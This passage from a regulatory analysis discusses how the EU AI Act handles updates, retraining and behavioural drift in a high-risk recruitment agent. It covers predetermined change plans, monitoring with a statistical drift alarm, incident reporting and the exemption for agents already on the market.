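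The provider might also retrain the agent's ranking component every quarter on recruiters' corrections. CERRE notes that even routine retraining on fresh data of the same kind can shift performance across demographic groups. If the plan specifies the data, the schedule and the performance limits for men and women, and the retrained version stays within those limits, the provider needs no new assessment. Recital 128 describes learning as "automatically adapting", which doesn't quite fit quarterly retraining by engineers, but the provider could still rely on Article 3(23), which excludes any planned change.

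Replacing the underlying model affects nearly everything the agent does, from reading a CV to choosing a tool. The definition of substantial modification doesn't depend on who makes the change, so the provider has to respond even if the supplier updates the model without asking. On a literal reading of Article 25, the supplier would then become the provider of the recruitment agent, because it is a third party that substantially modified the agent. Legislators are very unlikely to have intended this, but CERRE lists the interplay between model updates and the systems built on those models among the open questions.

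In 2027 a provider can't describe how a model from 2029 will read a CV, but it can set in advance the test that the model must pass. A plan that permits any model that passes would leave few changes subject to the rule, but naming one model would soon make the plan out of date. CERRE observes that providers have a strategic choice, because a broad first assessment means fewer new assessments later.

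The AI Office is preparing guidelines on this. CERRE recommends listing which changes count as substantial and which don't, as is done for medical device software, and wants routine updates to stay outside the rule. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to CERRE's series, would benefit from that. But CERRE also suggests considering a periodic check on whether many small updates add up to a substantial one. Such a check seems necessary, because if each update is allowed to raise the rate of wrongful rejections by 0.05 percentage points over the previous version, an agent that starts at 0.2% can pass five times and end at 0.45%, above its limit of 0.4%. The provider should therefore compare every version with the first.

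### Drift that nobody can trace

Drift is a gradual change in behavior that nobody decided on. Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent can't lawfully go on sale if nobody can trace its drift. The provider has to show that the agent stays within the limits of its assessment. But an agent's behavior varies from run to run even without drift, so an unusual result may be due to drift or chance. To find out which, the provider must be able to recreate the agent's earlier state, including its tools, memory and rules. Otherwise, the provider can't tell whether the agent is still within those limits, and can't demonstrate compliance with the requirements on oversight, accuracy, robustness and logging.

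For example, suppose that in week 30 the agent rejects a forklift driver whom it would probably have invited in week 1. If the provider kept a copy of the agent's memory from each week, it can run the application 20 times with each copy. Three rejections with the old memory and 17 with the new one would leave little doubt that the memory is responsible. Without the copies, the provider has no good way to investigate the rejection.

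For recruitment agents, Nannini and colleagues' argument has legal force only from December 2027. The high-risk rules it relies on were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them in July. When Nannini and colleagues called their conclusion "the current legal position, not a future regulatory risk" in April 2026, the claim was premature even under the original schedule.

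Apart from the date, the argument is convincing for drift that nobody can detect. But a provider may be able to measure how much its agent has changed without being able to explain why. For example, it could run the same 300 past applications through a copy of the live agent every week. If the results stay within the limits, the agent seems accurate enough for Article 15, whatever is happening in its memory. An explanation matters more for human oversight, because a recruiter who doesn't know that the agent's behavior has changed will look for the wrong errors.

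Taken strictly, the argument is also too broad, because no provider can rule out every unnoticed change, even in simple ranking software. Legislators evidently expected some problems to surface after release, since they required monitoring. It would be more workable to require providers to detect drift above a stated size within a stated time. Nannini and colleagues propose a minimum close to this: regular snapshots of the agent's tools, memory and rules, continuous comparison with its assessed behavior, automatic alarms, and a written procedure for deciding whether a change is substantial.

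The argument therefore rules out a careless way of building agents. The recruitment agent's provider can avoid much of the problem by clearing the memory after each vacancy and keeping the model version fixed. Companies that run groups of agents which delegate to one another have a harder task. Nannini and colleagues report that almost no validated methods exist for evaluating such groups.

### When a changed system is still the same system

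A version of this problem is the Ship of Theseus, the philosophical question of whether a ship remains the same after its planks are replaced one by one. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) applies a theory of such cases to the AI Act. Under this theory, a system remains the same if it keeps its function, the requirements that define when it works properly, and the degree to which it meets them, even if its parts change.

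Ferrario gives the example of a hospital system that sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month and adds fairness constraints and a new kind of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make changes of their own. Its accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists it is the same system, but many clinicians disagree. Under Ferrario's criteria, it is a different system unless the provider had planned the changes, because the new constraints and explanations altered the requirements.

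By the same criteria, the recruitment agent with a new model is still the same system if it does the same job equally well under the same requirements. These criteria are more sensible than treating every new operating system as a new product. But "equally well" needs a tolerance, because two tests of the same agent rarely give identical figures, and even a small improvement would otherwise create a new system. Ferrario also combines all the requirements into one overall level, which could hide unequal treatment of men and women, so the provider would do better to check each limit separately.

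Ferrario also argues that the act itself has no test for whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same system. This becomes a practical problem when agents have memory. A provider with 50 customers starts with 50 identical agents, and six months later each has notes about different managers. Evidence from one employer may not apply to another, so the provider needs to monitor agents at more than one.

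### Fixing the tests before the change

In December 2022 the US Congress authorized the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a medical device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and doesn't alter the device's intended use.

FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing an AI-enabled device have three parts. The first describes each modification in enough detail to test it. The second, the modification protocol, sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests with their pass marks, and how the update will reach users. The third compares the benefits and risks of the modifications, individually and together. If an update fails its test, the manufacturer records the failure and doesn't release the update.

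A similar plan for the recruitment agent might look like this:

| Planned change | Test | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| New version of the supplier's model | 4,000 past applications and all the hazard scenarios | At most nine wrongful rejections, and no new failures in the scenarios |
| Quarterly retraining | The same, with separate results for men and women | The same, with the difference between the groups inside its limit |
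| Memory of up to 500 notes | 1,000 applications with a full memory and again with an empty one | At most one percentage point more disagreement than between two runs with an empty memory |

Testing an update also takes less work than the first test. The panel has already judged the old version's 3,600 rejections. If the new model rejects 140 people whom the old one didn't, the panel needs to judge only those, which takes about 23 hours instead of 600. After several updates the provider will need fresh applications.

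The FDA reviews a plan before the manufacturer may use it, whereas the recruitment agent's provider would approve its own.

A plan normally covers only one system, even if other systems depend on it. CERRE describes a hospital where one system's risk scores feed into others that advise on anesthesia and monitor for complications after surgery. An update could follow the first system's plan and make that system more accurate, but still produce scores outside the input range for which the makers of the other systems validated them.

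### Monitoring after release

The act relies on monitoring to deal with unplanned changes. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, to evaluate whether the system still complies. Where relevant, the analysis must include the system's interactions with other AI systems. The European Commission's *Recital 155* calls monitoring "key" to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn. Employers hold much of the data, so the provider should secure access to it in its contracts.

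The provider must also include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The original text, still visible in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*, required the Commission to adopt a template for the plan through an implementing act by 2 February 2026. Under the omnibus, the Commission will instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The European Union justified this change by saying it gives providers flexibility. The new date is three months before the rules apply to recruitment agents, so a careful provider will have to draft its plan before it sees the template.

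### What a drift alarm catches

One simple monitoring tool is an alarm on a rate that should stay stable. At a smaller customer, the agent handles 500 applications a week and normally escalates 12% of them, or 60, to a recruiter. If the cases are independent, the weekly rate has a standard deviation of

√(0.12 × 0.88 / 500) ≈ 1.45 percentage points

Three standard deviations on either side of 12% span about 7.6% to 16.4%, so the alarm goes off at 38 escalations or fewer, or at 82 or more. An agent that hasn't changed would trigger it only about once in six years. This low rate of false alarms is useful because people stop reacting to alarms that are usually false.

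However, such a wide range misses moderate drift. If the agent becomes overconfident and its true escalation rate falls to 10%, the alarm has only about a 4% chance of going off in any week, so it would take 25 weeks on average. In that time, the agent would decide about 250 cases alone that it would once have sent to a recruiter. Averaging over four weeks narrows the range to about 9.8% to 14.2% and raises the chance of catching the drift within four weeks from about 15% to about 40%.

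The alarm also can't show whether the agent escalates the right cases. The agent might stop referring unfamiliar diplomas and start referring applications with typing errors, and the total would stay at 60. Wrongful rejections could double from two a week to four without changing the escalation rate. The provider still needs people to review a sample of rejections to find the wrongful ones.

If a provider recalculates the normal rate from recent weeks, the alarm can miss a slow drift because the accepted range moves with it. The first test results should remain the baseline until the provider decides to change it and records why.

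When the alarm goes off, the cause may be a change in the applicants. A recruitment campaign abroad, for example, would bring in more foreign diplomas and therefore more escalations. The 300 applications in the weekly check never change, so if their results have shifted too, the agent has probably changed. At 50 cents per application, the check costs €150 a week.

### Reporting serious incidents

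Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

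Most of the recruitment agent's individual errors would fall below this threshold. But if the provider discovers that the agent wrongly rejects women at eight times the rate of men, it has probably found a breach of discrimination law and should report it. The reporting deadline depends on when the provider learns of the incident, so it doesn't help applicants if nobody compares the two rates.

The provider must then investigate. Until it has informed the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule is hard to follow when the agent rewrites its own memory every day. The provider should save a copy of the memory, tools and model version as soon as it suspects an incident, and stop the agent if it can't save one.

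### Agents already on the market

A high-risk agent already on sale when the rules take effect is subject to the act only if its design changes significantly afterwards (Article 111(2)). The act's bans on certain practices apply regardless, and systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

For recruitment agents, the cutoff is 2 December 2027. In a recital to the omnibus, the European Union explains that the decisive date is when the first unit of a type and model went on the market. An employer that first subscribes in 2029 could therefore receive an agent that nobody has assessed under the act, provided its design has not changed since November 2027.

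A recital in the original act treats a "significant change" as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. AKOS's *High risk AI systems*, a page from the Slovenian communications regulator, also refers to the Commission's coming guidance on substantial modification when it explains this exemption. But the definition of substantial modification depends on which changes the provider planned in its initial conformity assessment, and an exempt agent never had one. An authority could conclude that the provider planned no changes, so any change that matters for compliance ends the exemption. A provider might reply that a change can't affect compliance with requirements that never applied. The authority's reading fits the omnibus better, because the omnibus recital limits the exemption to systems whose design "remains unchanged".

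The exemption will probably not last long for an agent that its provider updates every few weeks. The supplier will eventually retire the old model, and replacing it would almost certainly be a significant change. A provider that relies on the exemption therefore needs its tests and file ready by the day the supplier switches the model off.

Until then, the exemption discourages improvement. A provider that learns its agent misreads foreign diplomas could keep the exemption by doing nothing but lose it by redesigning the part that reads them. An exempt agent could also collect notes for two years and come to behave very differently without any change to its design. The act's logging and monitoring duties don't apply to exempt agents, so an authority that suspects a significant change may have no records to prove it.
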